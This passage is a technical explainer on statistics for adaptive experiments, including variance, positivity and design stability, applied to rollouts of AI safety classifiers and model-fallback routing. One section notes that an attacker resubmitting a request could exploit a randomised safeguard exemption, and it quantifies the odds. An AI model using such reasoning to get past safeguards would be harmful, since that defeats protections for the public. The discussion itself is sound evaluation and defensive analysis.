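The variance is 2.4 times as large when the estimator uses each unit's own probability instead of the average allocation. A developer using each unit's own probability would need about 480,000 conversations to match the precision that the average allocation gives with 200,000.

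The standard error of 0.046 points is the same as for ordinary averages because ADL-TMLE reduces to the difference between those averages when the developer records no characteristics and the outcome model predicts each arm's observed harm rate. The weighted errors then already add up to zero, so the update changes nothing. ADL-TMLE therefore has the same small bias, about 0.02 points when the classifiers are identical. Its interval also relies on the average allocation settling at a fixed value, but the gate in the running example leaves it at either 27.5% or 5%. The method differs from a simple comparison when the allocation depends on characteristics, as in the example with high-risk accounts.

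The gain over the 2008 version depends on how much the probabilities vary. For two periods of equal size, the factors for the new arm are:

| Share in each period | Mean of the inverses | Inverse of the mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, then 60% | 2.08 | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| 20%, then 50% | 3.50 | 2.86 | 1.2 |
| 5%, then 50% | 11.0 | 3.64 | 3.0 |
| 1%, then 50% | 51.0 | 3.92 | 13.0 |

The difference can matter a great deal in practice because rollouts often start cautiously. But a bandit whose probabilities stay between 40% and 60% gains almost nothing.

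### How much the outcome model contributes

The same choice of weights arises in off-policy evaluation, a machine learning method that uses logs from old policies to estimate how a different policy would perform. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) proposes "balanced" weights for logs from several policies. It shows that these weights, which use the average policy, keep the estimate unbiased. The paper treats the policies as fixed, so its result applies directly to a scheduled ramp but not to a gated one.

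The average policy alone is not always the best choice. Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, report that neither balanced weights nor a precision-weighted combination of separate estimates was consistently better in the 2017 analysis. Weighting by each policy's own probability was worse than the alternatives. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, resolved this problem by adding an outcome model. They showed that such an estimator has the lowest possible large-sample variance if the model converges to the truth.

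A common outcome shows why the model matters. Suppose a scheduled ramp gives the new version 5% of users in one period and 50% in the next, and 60% of its users return the following day. The variance of the estimated return rate, multiplied by the total number of users, is:

| Weights | No prediction | Correct prediction of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's own probability | 6.24 | 2.64 |
| Average allocation | 1.58 | 0.87 |

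Without a prediction, the precision-weighted combination has a variance of 1.57, slightly below that of the average-allocation estimate. With a correct prediction, the variance of the average-allocation estimate falls to 0.87, about the same as for the ordinary average of the new version's users. For analysts who don't want to fit a full outcome model, Huh and Seo offer a correction that uses only the logging policies and a few averages estimated from the data. It reaches the same limit if the policies vary in a way that captures the relevant pattern in the outcomes.

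### The efficiency result

Zhang and van der Laan prove that, in large samples, an adaptive experiment is as informative about the treatment effect as an ordinary experiment that assigns every unit independently at the average allocation. No regular estimator can have a lower variance in the adaptive experiment than the best regular estimator has in the ordinary one. Regular estimators exclude those that do unusually well at one effect size by doing badly at effects close to it. ADL-TMLE achieves the lowest variance possible for a regular estimator if its outcome model converges to the truth.

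In symbols, if ḡ settles to a limit ḡ_∞, then

√n × (estimate − ATE) → N(0, V(ḡ_∞))

V(g) = E[σ_1²(W)/g(1 | W) + σ_0²(W)/g(0 | W) + (Δ(W) − ATE)²]

Here σ_a²(W) is the variance of outcomes in arm a among units with characteristics W, and Δ(W) is the average effect on those units. The first two terms come from the noise in each arm, which a better allocation can reduce. The last term, which no allocation can reduce, arises because the effect varies with W and the experiment contains a chance mix of units. The ATE here is an average over the population the units come from, not only the units in the experiment.

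Li and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Semiparametric Efficiency in Sequential Experiments*, prove a lower bound for a wider class of designs. It covers any design that assigns units using only information already available, including stratified experiments and those that balance the arms' characteristics. The bound also holds at a fixed sample size, not just in the limit, for estimators that are unbiased at the true distribution and to first order around it:

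Var(estimate) ≥ V(ē)/n

Their average allocation ē differs slightly because it averages over possible repetitions of the experiment as well as over units. This makes the bound a poor guide to the running example. If the classifiers are identical, the new one's share rises about half the time, so ē is about 16% and its inverse is 6.2. But any single rollout has an average allocation of either 27.5% or 5%, and the inverses of these, 3.6 and 20, have a mean of 11.8. By Jensen's inequality again, the chance variation between rollouts keeps the usual estimators well above the bound.

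### Simulated coverage

Zhang and van der Laan (2025) tested ADL-TMLE in 5,000 simulated runs of each design. Every run started with 1,000 units and added 250 at each later time point, up to the tenth. The noise in each arm depended strongly on one measured characteristic. One main design, "benefit-driven", moved each kind of unit towards the arm that seemed better for it. The other followed Neyman allocation within each kind of unit.

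| Time point | Coverage, benefit-driven | Variance, benefit-driven | Coverage, Neyman | Variance, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.7% | 0.062 | 92.9% | 0.055 |
| 4 | 94.4% | 0.054 | 92.3% | 0.037 |
| 6 | 95.0% | 0.050 | 92.0% | 0.029 |
| 8 | 94.6% | 0.048 | 92.6% | 0.023 |
| 10 | 94.2% | 0.049 | 92.6% | 0.020 |

The intervals under the benefit-driven design had close to 95% coverage, but the last 500 units made no detectable difference to the variance. The design lowered the minimum probability for the apparently worse arm from 37% in the first added batch to under 1% in the fifth, so later units provided almost no new information about that arm. Using the average allocation reduces the effect of small probabilities on the variance, but it can't make up for data that weren't collected. ADL-TMLE also had a lower variance than the 2008 version under both designs.

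Coverage under Neyman allocation was 92.0 to 92.9%. With 5,000 runs, chance would move the measured coverage only about 0.3 points from a true value of 95%, so it doesn't explain the shortfall. When Zhang and van der Laan rebuilt the intervals using the actual spread of the estimates across runs instead of the standard error estimated within each run, coverage rose to between 94.4 and 95.1%. The estimates were therefore close to normally distributed around the truth, and the shortfall arose because the estimated standard errors were about 10% too small.

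A plausible explanation is the same selective correction that biases ordinary averages. Under Neyman allocation, an arm whose noise is underestimated early gets less data, so the error tends to persist, while an overestimate brings more data that correct it. The estimated noise is then too low on average, and so is the standard error. The benefit-driven design doesn't use noise estimates to set its allocation, which would explain its better coverage.

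The simulations in Zhang and van der Laan (2026) show a similar shortfall in coverage, although the evidence is weaker. In these simulations, 2,000 participants received treatment in two or three stages, and the estimated effect was that of starting at one stage instead of the next. The variance estimate combined the spread of the D_i values within each of five cohorts, so that differences between cohorts didn't count as noise. With two stages, coverage for the first effect was still only 92.6 to 93.2%. With three stages, coverage ranged from 94.2 to 95.6%. Each setting had only 500 runs, so chance could move these figures by about a percentage point.

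In the same simulations, the two-stage version with equal weight on both effects had a mean variance of 0.029 under a fixed 50% allocation. The adaptive design lowered this to 0.022 when the estimate used each participant's own probabilities, and to 0.019 when it used the average allocation. An ideal design that knew the best allocation from the start reached 0.017. Most of the improvement therefore came from the adaptive design, and averaging removed more than half of the remaining gap to the ideal.

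A developer who uses Neyman allocation should therefore simulate the planned rollout before relying on a nominal 95% interval.

### Steering the average towards the best allocation

If precision depends on the average allocation, the experimenter should aim to bring the average, and not just the next probability, to its best value. Zhang and van der Laan propose a design that does this. After an initial phase, it estimates the Neyman allocation for each new unit and averages these estimates to smooth out noise. If the smoothed target is t and the average over the first i units is ḡ_i, the next unit gets the new version with probability

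g_(i+1) = (i + 1) × t − i × ḡ_i

cut off at 0 and 1. The calculation is separate for each kind of unit.

Suppose each of the first 1,000 units had a 50% chance of getting the new version, and the target is now 55%. The formula gives 1,001 × 0.55 − 500 = 50.55, so the cut-off sets the probability to 1. If the target doesn't change, the next 111 or so units all get the new version before the average reaches 55%, and the probability then settles at 55%. Standard Neyman allocation would use 55% straight away, but the average over the first 1,250 units would be only 51%.

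In the 2025 simulations, this design consistently had lower variance than standard Neyman allocation and came closer to the ideal. But the run of 111 units with no comparison arm is a serious drawback for a developer, because any change in traffic during the run could be mistaken for an effect of the new version. The developer could instead spread the correction over a whole batch by giving the next 250 units a 75% chance of the new version. This also brings the average to 55%, and both arms keep receiving traffic.

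Li and Simchi-Levi tested batched designs with the same aim on data from HELPMed, a randomised study in which people used one of four AI assistants to judge medical scenarios. The study split 2,400 interactions evenly among the assistants. The outcome was whether the person chose the right course of action. Li and Simchi-Levi drew repeated samples from these data and estimated how three of the assistants compared with the fourth, the baseline. In the most favourable settings, their adaptive designs reduced the total mean squared error by about 5–8% relative to an even split. Designs given the best allocation in advance reduced it by roughly 5–13%.

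A developer could get much of this gain without adapting. The baseline appears in all three comparisons, so its noise counts three times. If the four assistants have equally noisy outcomes, Li and Simchi-Levi's formula for the best allocation gives the baseline √3 times as much traffic as each of the others, or about 37% of the total. Fixing that split in advance would lower the part of the variance that depends on the allocation by about 7%.

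## When some requests can never reach one arm

If a kind of request never reaches one of the arms, no estimator or traffic split can supply the missing outcomes. Safety systems create such gaps by design, because when a classifier blocks a dangerous request, no one can observe what an unblocked answer would have led to. Statisticians use the term positivity for the condition that every kind of request has some chance of reaching each arm.

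### Three failures of positivity

An estimator that weights each unit by its own allocation probability needs every unit to have some chance of getting each arm. With w for the unit's characteristics, this means

g_i(a | w) > 0 for every unit i, every arm a and every kind of unit w

For the average-allocation estimator, Zhang and van der Laan require only that the average stay above some fixed minimum ζ:

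ḡ(a | w) ≥ ζ > 0 for every arm a and every kind of unit w

The difference matters when an arm gets no traffic for a while. Suppose the new classifier in the running example starts at 50%, passes its check and then takes over all traffic. The old classifier gets half of the first 100,000 conversations and none of the second 100,000. IPW can't estimate the old classifier's harm rate over both periods without bias, because no second-period conversation could be assigned to it. But its average allocation is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, so the average-allocation estimator can use all 200,000 conversations. If the harm rate is 1% for the old classifier and 0.8% for the new one, using both periods instead of only the first reduces the standard error of the estimated difference from 0.060 to 0.050 percentage points.

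This repair relies on the estimator's assumption of stable outcomes, because the second period has no data on the old classifier. If a new jailbreak doubled both classifiers' harm rates in the second period, the new classifier's rate over the whole rollout would be 1.33%. It would then look worse than the old one, whose measured rate would still be 1%.

Averaging can't help if the gap lasts for the whole experiment. If company policy sends every high-risk conversation to the new classifier in both periods, the old classifier's average allocation for those conversations is also zero. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, call this a structural violation of positivity. The average treatment effect may then be unidentifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it.

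A probability can also be above zero but so small that a few units dominate the result. Suppose the old classifier has a 0.1% chance of receiving each of 20,000 high-risk conversations, and lets harm through in 4% of those it screens. It receives about 20 conversations, and each counts as 1,000. There is a 45% chance that it lets no harm through, which would make both the estimated harm rate and its standard error zero. Harm in a single conversation would raise the estimate to 5%. Using the average allocation would not help, because it is also 0.1%.

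*Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) distinguishes these near violations from practical ones, where a combination is possible but barely appears in the sample. A developer who logs the allocation probabilities can tell whether a missing combination was impossible or just rare, which analysts of observational data often can't.

### When a flag decides which model answers

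Safety routing in Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two models from Claude developer Anthropic, creates a structural violation. Safety classifiers run on every request, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable Opus model may answer instead. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the model picker stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

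Comparing the two models' logs therefore means comparing different requests. Suppose users find 80% of Fable's answers to unflagged requests helpful, and 50% of Opus's answers to flagged ones. Fable may be ten points better on every kind of request, with flagged requests harder to answer well. Opus would then have scored 70% on the unflagged requests, and Fable 60% on the flagged ones. Or the models may be equally good, in which case Opus would have scored 80% on the unflagged requests, and Fable 50% on the flagged ones. The logs would be the same in both cases, however many requests arrive.

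IPW can make the problem worse when the outcome is harm. Flagged requests that Fable never answered add nothing to its weighted total, just as if it had answered them harmlessly. An algorithm that searched the logs for the best fallback rule could therefore select one that has Fable answer everything. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that gaps like this can drastically mislead algorithms that learn from logged decisions.

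The logs contain some Opus answers to ordinary requests because the picker stays on Opus after a fallback. But these requests come from conversations that set off a classifier and from users who did not switch back. Account history can matter too. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have similar fallbacks, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as one way of refining their safeguards. Two accounts could then get different treatment for the same request because of the accounts' characteristics rather than random assignment.

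Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, but it can supply only some of the missing outcomes because Anthropic initially restricted it to selected users such as cyberdefenders. Their results can show how much legitimate professionals gain from unrestricted answers, but they provide little evidence about misuse by the general public.

Randomised experiments could still identify two useful effects. The developer could check each request before any model answers, then randomly assign the unflagged ones to Fable or Opus to measure the effect of the model on those requests. Or it could randomise users between two whole products, Fable with its classifiers and fallback, and Opus alone. Every user could get either product, so positivity would hold for all traffic, and the result would help the developer decide which product to offer. Neither experiment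 could show how Fable would have answered the flagged requests, or how much harm the fallback prevented.

The analyst has to define "unflagged" by a check that comes before the draw. Fable's classifiers can also stop an answer partway through, and whether they do may depend on what Fable was writing. If the analyst dropped those requests from the Fable arm alone, the requests left in that arm would be the ones that went well. It is better to keep them and treat the block as part of what Fable does.

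The group of unflagged requests also changes whenever the classifier does. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. An effect measured on unflagged requests in July would therefore cover fewer biology questions than one measured in September.

How much the missing group matters depends on the outcome. Suppose 4% of requests are flagged, and a randomised test shows that Fable's answers to the rest are helpful ten percentage points more often than Opus's. Opus scores 50% on flagged requests, and Fable's unknown score must lie between 0 and 100%. Without the fallback, Fable's advantage across all requests would be between 7.6 and 11.6 points, which is still informative. For harm, the same calculation gives a range four points wide, which is several times the harm rates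 a developer is trying to compare.

Extra assumptions can narrow such ranges. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that the expected outcome changes only gradually with a unit's characteristics. Data on some units then limit the possible expected outcomes for similar units without data. This assumption seems weakest for misuse, where a small change in a request can make a legitimate question dangerous.

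Outside evaluators of Fable 5 faced the same gap. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers in its scores. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A score that includes fallback answers measures the product. Counting refusals as failures gives a lower bound on Fable's score without its safeguards, because answering those questions could not have lowered it.

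### What shadow deployment adds and omits

In a shadow deployment, two classifiers can judge the same request, so the developer observes one outcome, the flag itself, for both. Suppose that among a million requests the old classifier flags 730 and the new one flags 500, including 400 that the old one also flags. The new classifier flags 230 fewer, with a standard error of about 21, compared with about 35 if each classifier had judged a separate million requests. The developer can also read the 430 requests on which the two disagree.

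Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report shadow results for a system that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks. A cheap probe reads the guarded model's internal activations and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a more expensive classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, which Cunningham and colleagues compare with 0.38% for the earlier system in Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The two figures measure different things:

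| | Earlier system: 0.38% | Newer system: 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts | Increase in refusals over the same model without classifiers | Share of queries that the system flagged for refusal |
| Traffic | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | Production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 |
| Model guarded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Content to block | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

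An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is only 19 extra refusals, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because random variation leaves a range of roughly 0.2% to 0.55%. Measuring per conversation instead of per query might explain much of it. If each query independently had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, a conversation with eight queries would have a 0.4% chance of at least one flag.

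The comparison table in Cunningham and colleagues includes another baseline, their own implementation of the last-generation system. It refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the newer system's rate is about 30% lower. Two intermediate versions had even lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%. According to a figure caption, each rate comes from the first week after that system's deployment, so these rates don't compare the systems on the same traffic either.

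Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls the 0.05% refusal rate an 87% drop, which is correct only against the 0.38% baseline. It also describes the figure as refusals of "harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the proportion of queries refused, which could include harmful ones. Someone would have to label the flagged queries to tell the harmless ones from the harmful ones.

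Shadow flags can also differ from the flags a live system would produce. A live block might end a conversation that continues in shadow, so only the first flag in each conversation is free of this problem. If another classifier is already blocking answers, the new one can't score text the model never wrote. Attackers can test their prompts against a live classifier but get no feedback from one in shadow.

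The largest gap is still users' reactions to a block. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, Constellation Research reported "a bit of backlash" over the downgrades to Opus 4.8, a reaction that flag counts would not have predicted. Anthropic said it would make the switch visible.

### A minimum chance for every request

The most direct remedy is a floor, a minimum probability of assigning each kind of request to each arm. In the rollout that went from 50% to 100%, the developer could have stopped at 95%. About 5,000 second-period conversations would then have gone to the old classifier. With harm rates of 1% and 0.8%, this would have let through about ten more harmful replies. But the developer could have compared the classifiers within the second period, and a new jailbreak would have affected both arms.

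The payments company Stripe has used a probability floor where a model's decision would otherwise be certain. Its fraud model blocks payments with high risk scores, so Stripe can't see which of those payments were really fraudulent. In the conference talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes letting through a random 5% of the payments the model would have blocked and giving each a weight of 20.

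Manapat illustrates this with a million invented payments, of which 100,000 score above the blocking threshold. Stripe lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 fraudulent payments above the threshold. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below it, so the model catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. The sampling error on the 80,000 is only about 1,200, but Stripe had to let 4,000 fraudulent payments through to get the estimate.

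With a uniform floor, much of that cost comes from letting through obvious fraud. Manapat therefore recommends letting through more payments near the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the highest scores. This limits the losses, but a payment let through at a rate of one in 10,000 gets a weight of 10,000 and can dominate an estimate about high-scoring fraud.

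### Changing the weights or the population

Analysts can also deal with small probabilities after the experiment. Clipping caps the weights, trimming drops the units with extreme probabilities, and overlap weighting counts each kind of unit in proportion to g(1 − g), which is largest when g is 50%. Liu and colleagues treat trimming and overlap weighting as changes to the target population. Both estimate a weighted average of the effects on different kinds of unit:

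weighted effect = E[h(W) × Δ(W)] / E[h(W)]

Here Δ(W) is the average effect on units with characteristics W, and h(W) is the weight those units get. The average treatment effect uses h = 1 for every unit. Trimming sets h to 0 for the units it drops, and overlap weighting sets h to g(1 − g).

Consider once more the 100,000 conversations of which a fifth are high-risk, with harm rates of 4% and 0.25% that the new classifier halves. Suppose it gets 99% of the high-risk conversations and 50% of the others. The true average effect is a fall of 0.50 percentage points, but the methods give different estimates on average:

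| Method | Treatment of high-risk conversations | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| IPW | Those on the old classifier count 100 times | −0.50 points |
| Clipping weights at 10 | Those on the old classifier count 10 times | +0.22 points |
| Trimming outside 10–90% | None of them count | −0.125 points |
| Overlap weighting | They make up about 1% of the target population | −0.14 points |

Clipping reverses the sign because it removes nine-tenths of the high-risk harm from the old classifier's total and almost nothing from the new one's. It also reduces the standard error from about 0.28 to 0.04 points, so the wrong estimate looks precise. With AIPW, clipping affects only the part of the outcome that the prediction misses, so a good prediction makes clipping much safer.

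Trimming and overlap weighting correctly estimate effects for the populations they target, but here those populations consist almost entirely of low-risk conversations. This may be acceptable for a new language model that most people use for ordinary tasks, but for a safety classifier it leaves out the conversations that matter most. Some newer methods make the bias from trimming or clipping vanish as the sample grows, but Liu and colleagues point out that they work only for random violations of positivity, not structural ones.

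### Comparing requests near the threshold

If a system acts whenever a score exceeds a threshold, requests just above the threshold should be similar to those just below it. A regression discontinuity design compares their outcomes. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used this design to study Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement, with data on 412 million comments. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. It deleted comments above a higher threshold and warned the people who posted them. The analysis allowed for comments that were treated differently from what their score implied, for instance because users reported them.

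Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads with 20 or fewer comments, including by other participants. People whose comments were deleted posted less at first, then gradually returned to their earlier rate, but they continued to break fewer rules. Hiding comments had small effects that were not statistically significant. These results apply only at the thresholds, so deleting an explicit threat could have a different effect from deleting a borderline remark.

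A developer could try this with Fable's fallback, but users can influence which side of the threshold their requests fall on. Anthropic says that editing an earlier message before retrying often helps. If persistent users edit their requests until they pass, they will be more common just below the threshold than just above it, so the two groups will no longer be comparable. Analysing only first attempts would reduce this problem.

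Threshold comparisons are also imprecise. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, study a compromise that randomises only the borderline cases. In their main model, half of the units get the treatment and the outcome follows a straight line in the score within each arm. If the middle share Δ of units is randomised, the precision relative to a pure threshold comparison is

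1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

A threshold comparison needs 4 times as many units as an experiment that randomises everyone, 2.3 times as many as one that randomises the middle half, and only 1.2 times as many as one that randomises the middle fifth. Safety classifiers act on far fewer than half of all requests, so another of their examples is closer to this case. In it, randomising only the second-highest tenth of scores reduced the variance of the most important coefficient to about 60% of that in a comparable threshold design.

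Outside the randomised band, these estimates still depend on the straight lines. Owen and Varian note that replacing probabilities of 0, 50% and 100% with ε, 50% and 1 − ε would allow an analysis based on potential outcomes instead. This restores positivity for every request, but a safety classifier would have to let through a small random share of the most dangerous ones.

A less risky experiment could test an update to Fable's biology safeguards. According to Anthropic, the classifier at launch blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign, and the August update let many of them through. A developer could introduce such an update by randomly assigning users to the old or new classifier. The two arms would treat a request differently only if the classifiers disagreed about it. Positivity would hold because any request could go to either classifier, even though requests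 that both classifiers flag would never reach Fable.

### When to withhold a safeguard at random

Random withholding is easiest to defend when the possible loss is limited and someone can repay it. Manapat imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 a month of deliberate fraud for evaluation. A developer can't set a similar budget for a biological weapon. With a classifier that flags 0.05% of traffic, a 5% floor would release 25 flagged requests per million requests, but one of them could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic cited this kind of risk as its reason for blocking almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5.

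The people who might be harmed are often not the users in the experiment, so the users' consent isn't enough to justify it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raise this objection to randomly exempting content from moderation, and add that malicious actors could exploit the randomisation. If the system gives each flagged request a new 5% chance of exemption, someone who submits the same request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it through at least once, and someone who submits it 60 times has a 95% chance. Randomising once per account prevents this, but it leaves one account in 20 without the safeguard for the whole test, and an attacker can open more accounts.

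Medical researchers usually require equipoise, or uncertainty about which treatment is better. *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification* (2020) argues that when nearly all patients of some kind get the same treatment, the evidence for it is apparently already strong, so there is less need to estimate its effect. That inference is weaker for AI safeguards, since a developer may block a whole category of requests because the worst case is severe, with little evidence about how often blocking helps. The lack of evidence then harms legitimate users, as it did biologists when Fable 5 redirected their questions.

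Uncertainty is therefore a reason to experiment, but it does not make every experiment acceptable. Randomising borderline requests between two classifiers seems defensible if both block the clearly dangerous requests and the rest could plausibly cause only limited harm. It does not seem defensible to randomly exempt requests that may seek help with a weapon from the safeguards. Developers can instead use red-teaming for those requests, in which recruited testers attack the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues recorded about 198,000 attempts against their final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. This is evidence of how hard the system is to defeat, but it doesn't measure how much harm real users would have done without the system.

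## When the allocation never settles

The normal approximation for IPW requires the total variance to be nearly the same in every repetition of the experiment, and the average-allocation estimator requires the average allocation to approach a fixed value. An adaptive rollout can violate both conditions no matter how much traffic it gets, most easily when the two versions are about equally good.

### What has to settle

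Suppose the units and their potential outcomes are fixed, so that only the random draws vary. The variance of the IPW estimate of the average treatment effect, multiplied by n, then depends on

V = (1/n) × Σ [Y_i(1)² × (1 − g_i)/g_i + Y_i(0)² × g_i/(1 − g_i) + 2 × Y_i(1) × Y_i(0)]

The allocation probabilities g_i are the only part of V that can differ between repetitions. An interval based on a single variance is right only if V approaches a fixed number. *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* gives two conditions meant to ensure this:

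Strong stability: g_i → g*, a fixed value between 0 and 1

Weak stability: (1/n) × Σ 1/g_i and (1/n) × Σ 1/(1 − g_i) → fixed values

Under strong stability, every unit eventually has almost the same probability. Weak stability allows individual probabilities to keep changing as long as the averages of their inverses converge. Both versions of the theorem require every g_i to stay between some δ and 1 − δ.

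To estimate the variance from the data under weak stability, *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* also has to assume that the average of the g_i settles. Its formula multiplies the average inverse probability by the average squared outcome, which is correct only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. Suppose a scheduled ramp raises the new classifier's assignment probability from 5% to 50% between two equal periods, while its harm rate falls from 2% to 1%. The new arm's part of V is (0.02 × 19 + 0.01 × 1)/2 = 0.195, but the formula gives 0.015 × 10 = 0.15, which is too low because the first period had both the higher harm rate and the larger weights.

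### Two coin designs

Two classic rules for keeping the arms balanced show the difference between the conditions. In the simplest form of Wei's adaptive coin design, the chance that the next unit gets the new version equals the share of earlier units that got the old one. If seven of the first ten units got the new version, the next unit has a 30% chance of getting it. After 1,000 units, the same lead of four (502 to 498) makes that chance 49.8%. The probability approaches one half, so the design is strongly stable.

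Efron's biased coin takes account only of which arm is behind. With a bias of 0.7, that arm gets the next unit with probability 70%, and a fair coin decides when the arms are level. The probability of the new version keeps jumping between 30%, 50% and 70%, so the design is not strongly stable. But each value has a fixed long-run frequency. The arms are level before two-sevenths of the draws, and the other two values share the rest equally. The average inverse probability therefore settles at

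2/7 × 1/0.5 + 5/14 × (1/0.3 + 1/0.7) ≈ 2.27

which makes the design weakly stable. A fair coin would give 2, so IPW pays for the tighter balance with a somewhat higher variance.

Both rules depend only on earlier assignments, so anyone can simulate their probabilities before the experiment starts. Rules that respond to outcomes are harder to check. For Neyman allocation, *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* suggests that such a simulation may need further conditions on the potential outcomes, but does not resolve the question.

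### The gated ramp

The gate in the running example is not stable if the two classifiers are equally good. Suppose both let harm through in the same 1% of conversations. The new one passes the check about half the time, and the rollout then ends in one of two states:

| | Gate passes | Gate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average allocation to the new classifier | 27.5% | 5% |
| Average inverse probability, new classifier | 11 | 20 |
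| Average inverse probability, old classifier | 1.53 | 1.05 |
| V | 0.125 | 0.211 |
| Standard error of the IPW difference | 0.079 points | 0.103 points |

More traffic doesn't help, because the true difference is zero and the sign of the measured one stays a matter of chance.

An analyst who used the average of the two variances in every rollout would get a standard error of 0.092 points. The resulting 95% interval would contain the true difference in about 98% of the rollouts that pass and 92% of those that fail. Its average coverage over all rollouts would be close to 95%, which would hide the problem.

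The gate does settle if the classifiers differ and the sample is large enough. A new classifier with a harm rate of 0.8% passes 94% of the time with the planned traffic, and almost always with ten times as much. But one with a rate of 0.96% passes only 61% of the time with the planned traffic, and 81% with ten times as much. Whether the design is stable in practice therefore depends on the size of the effect, which the experiment is meant to measure.

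### Bandits with equal arms

Thompson sampling has the same weakness. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, simulated 20,000 experiments of 10,000 units each with two identical arms. Under Thompson sampling, an arm's share ranged anywhere from almost none of the units to almost all of them. Under a standard upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, each arm got close to half of the units in most experiments. They also prove that the UCB shares settle whatever the difference between the arms.

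Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, explain the instability with a short formula. Consider a version of Thompson sampling that draws each arm's value from a normal distribution around its average, with variance 1/N_k after N_k units. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that arm 1 gets the next unit is

Φ((m_1 − m_2) / √(1/N_1 + 1/N_2))

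where m_1 and m_2 are the averages so far and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The quantity in brackets is the arm's lead measured in standard errors. If arm 1 is one standard error ahead, it gets the next unit with probability 84%, whether the experiment has had a thousand users or a million. As data arrive, the gap between identical arms shrinks, but the standard error shrinks at the same rate, so chance leads never stop mattering.

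UCB rules avoid this because their bonus for uncertainty is larger than the noise in the averages. With T planned units, a common bonus is √(2 ln T / N_k), while the noise is of order 1/√N_k. In a long experiment the bonus determines which arm gets the next unit, and it favours whichever arm has had fewer. According to Yan and Zhong, Khamaru and Zhang (2024) proved that this bonus is enough for stability. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, states more generally that an arm's count settles exactly when the influence of noise on it becomes negligible. UCB-type rules that explore too little can therefore be unstable.

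Han proves that under Thompson sampling, an arm's count settles if the arm is inferior or the only best one, and stays random if the arm is tied for best. An inferior arm's count comes close to 2σ² ln T / Δ², where T is the number of users, Δ is the arm's gap from the best arm, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With a million users and a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation, that is about 2,800 users.

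This literature uses "stable" differently from *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments*. A bandit is stable if each arm's count stays close to a predictable number that keeps growing, even if the arm's share of traffic falls towards zero. Ordinary averages and their usual standard errors are then valid in large samples. IPW may still fail, because the inverse probabilities can grow without limit.

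### Making Thompson sampling stable

A developer can fix Thompson sampling by making it less sensitive to small leads. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) multiplies the variance of each draw by a factor that grows slowly with the length of the experiment. With a factor of 10, an arm that is one standard error ahead has a 62% chance of getting the next unit, instead of 84%. In the paper's simulation with four arms and 10,000 units, the factor was about 9.7, and ordinary confidence intervals had close to their nominal coverage at every level from 75% to 99%.

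Halder and colleagues prove the result for normally distributed outcomes and at most two tied best arms. Yan and Zhong extend it to any fixed number of ties and a wider class of outcomes, and they allow the factor to grow arbitrarily slowly. They also analyse a rule that leaves the variance unchanged and adds a UCB-style bonus to each arm's average. In 5,000 simulated runs with three tied best arms and three worse ones, the coverage of 95% intervals was close to 95% under both rules and clearly lower under ordinary Thompson sampling.

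This stability requires assigning more users to inferior arms. Yan and Zhong use a factor of (1 + ln ln T)² by default, which is about 13 for a million users. Their large-sample formula then predicts that about 30,000 users will be assigned to an arm that is a tenth of a standard deviation worse, compared with 2,800 without the factor. This may be acceptable for small differences in how much users like a chatbot, but less so if the inferior arm lets more harm through. The guarantee also requires the factor to grow without limit, so a fixed factor of 10 reduces the instability without removing it.

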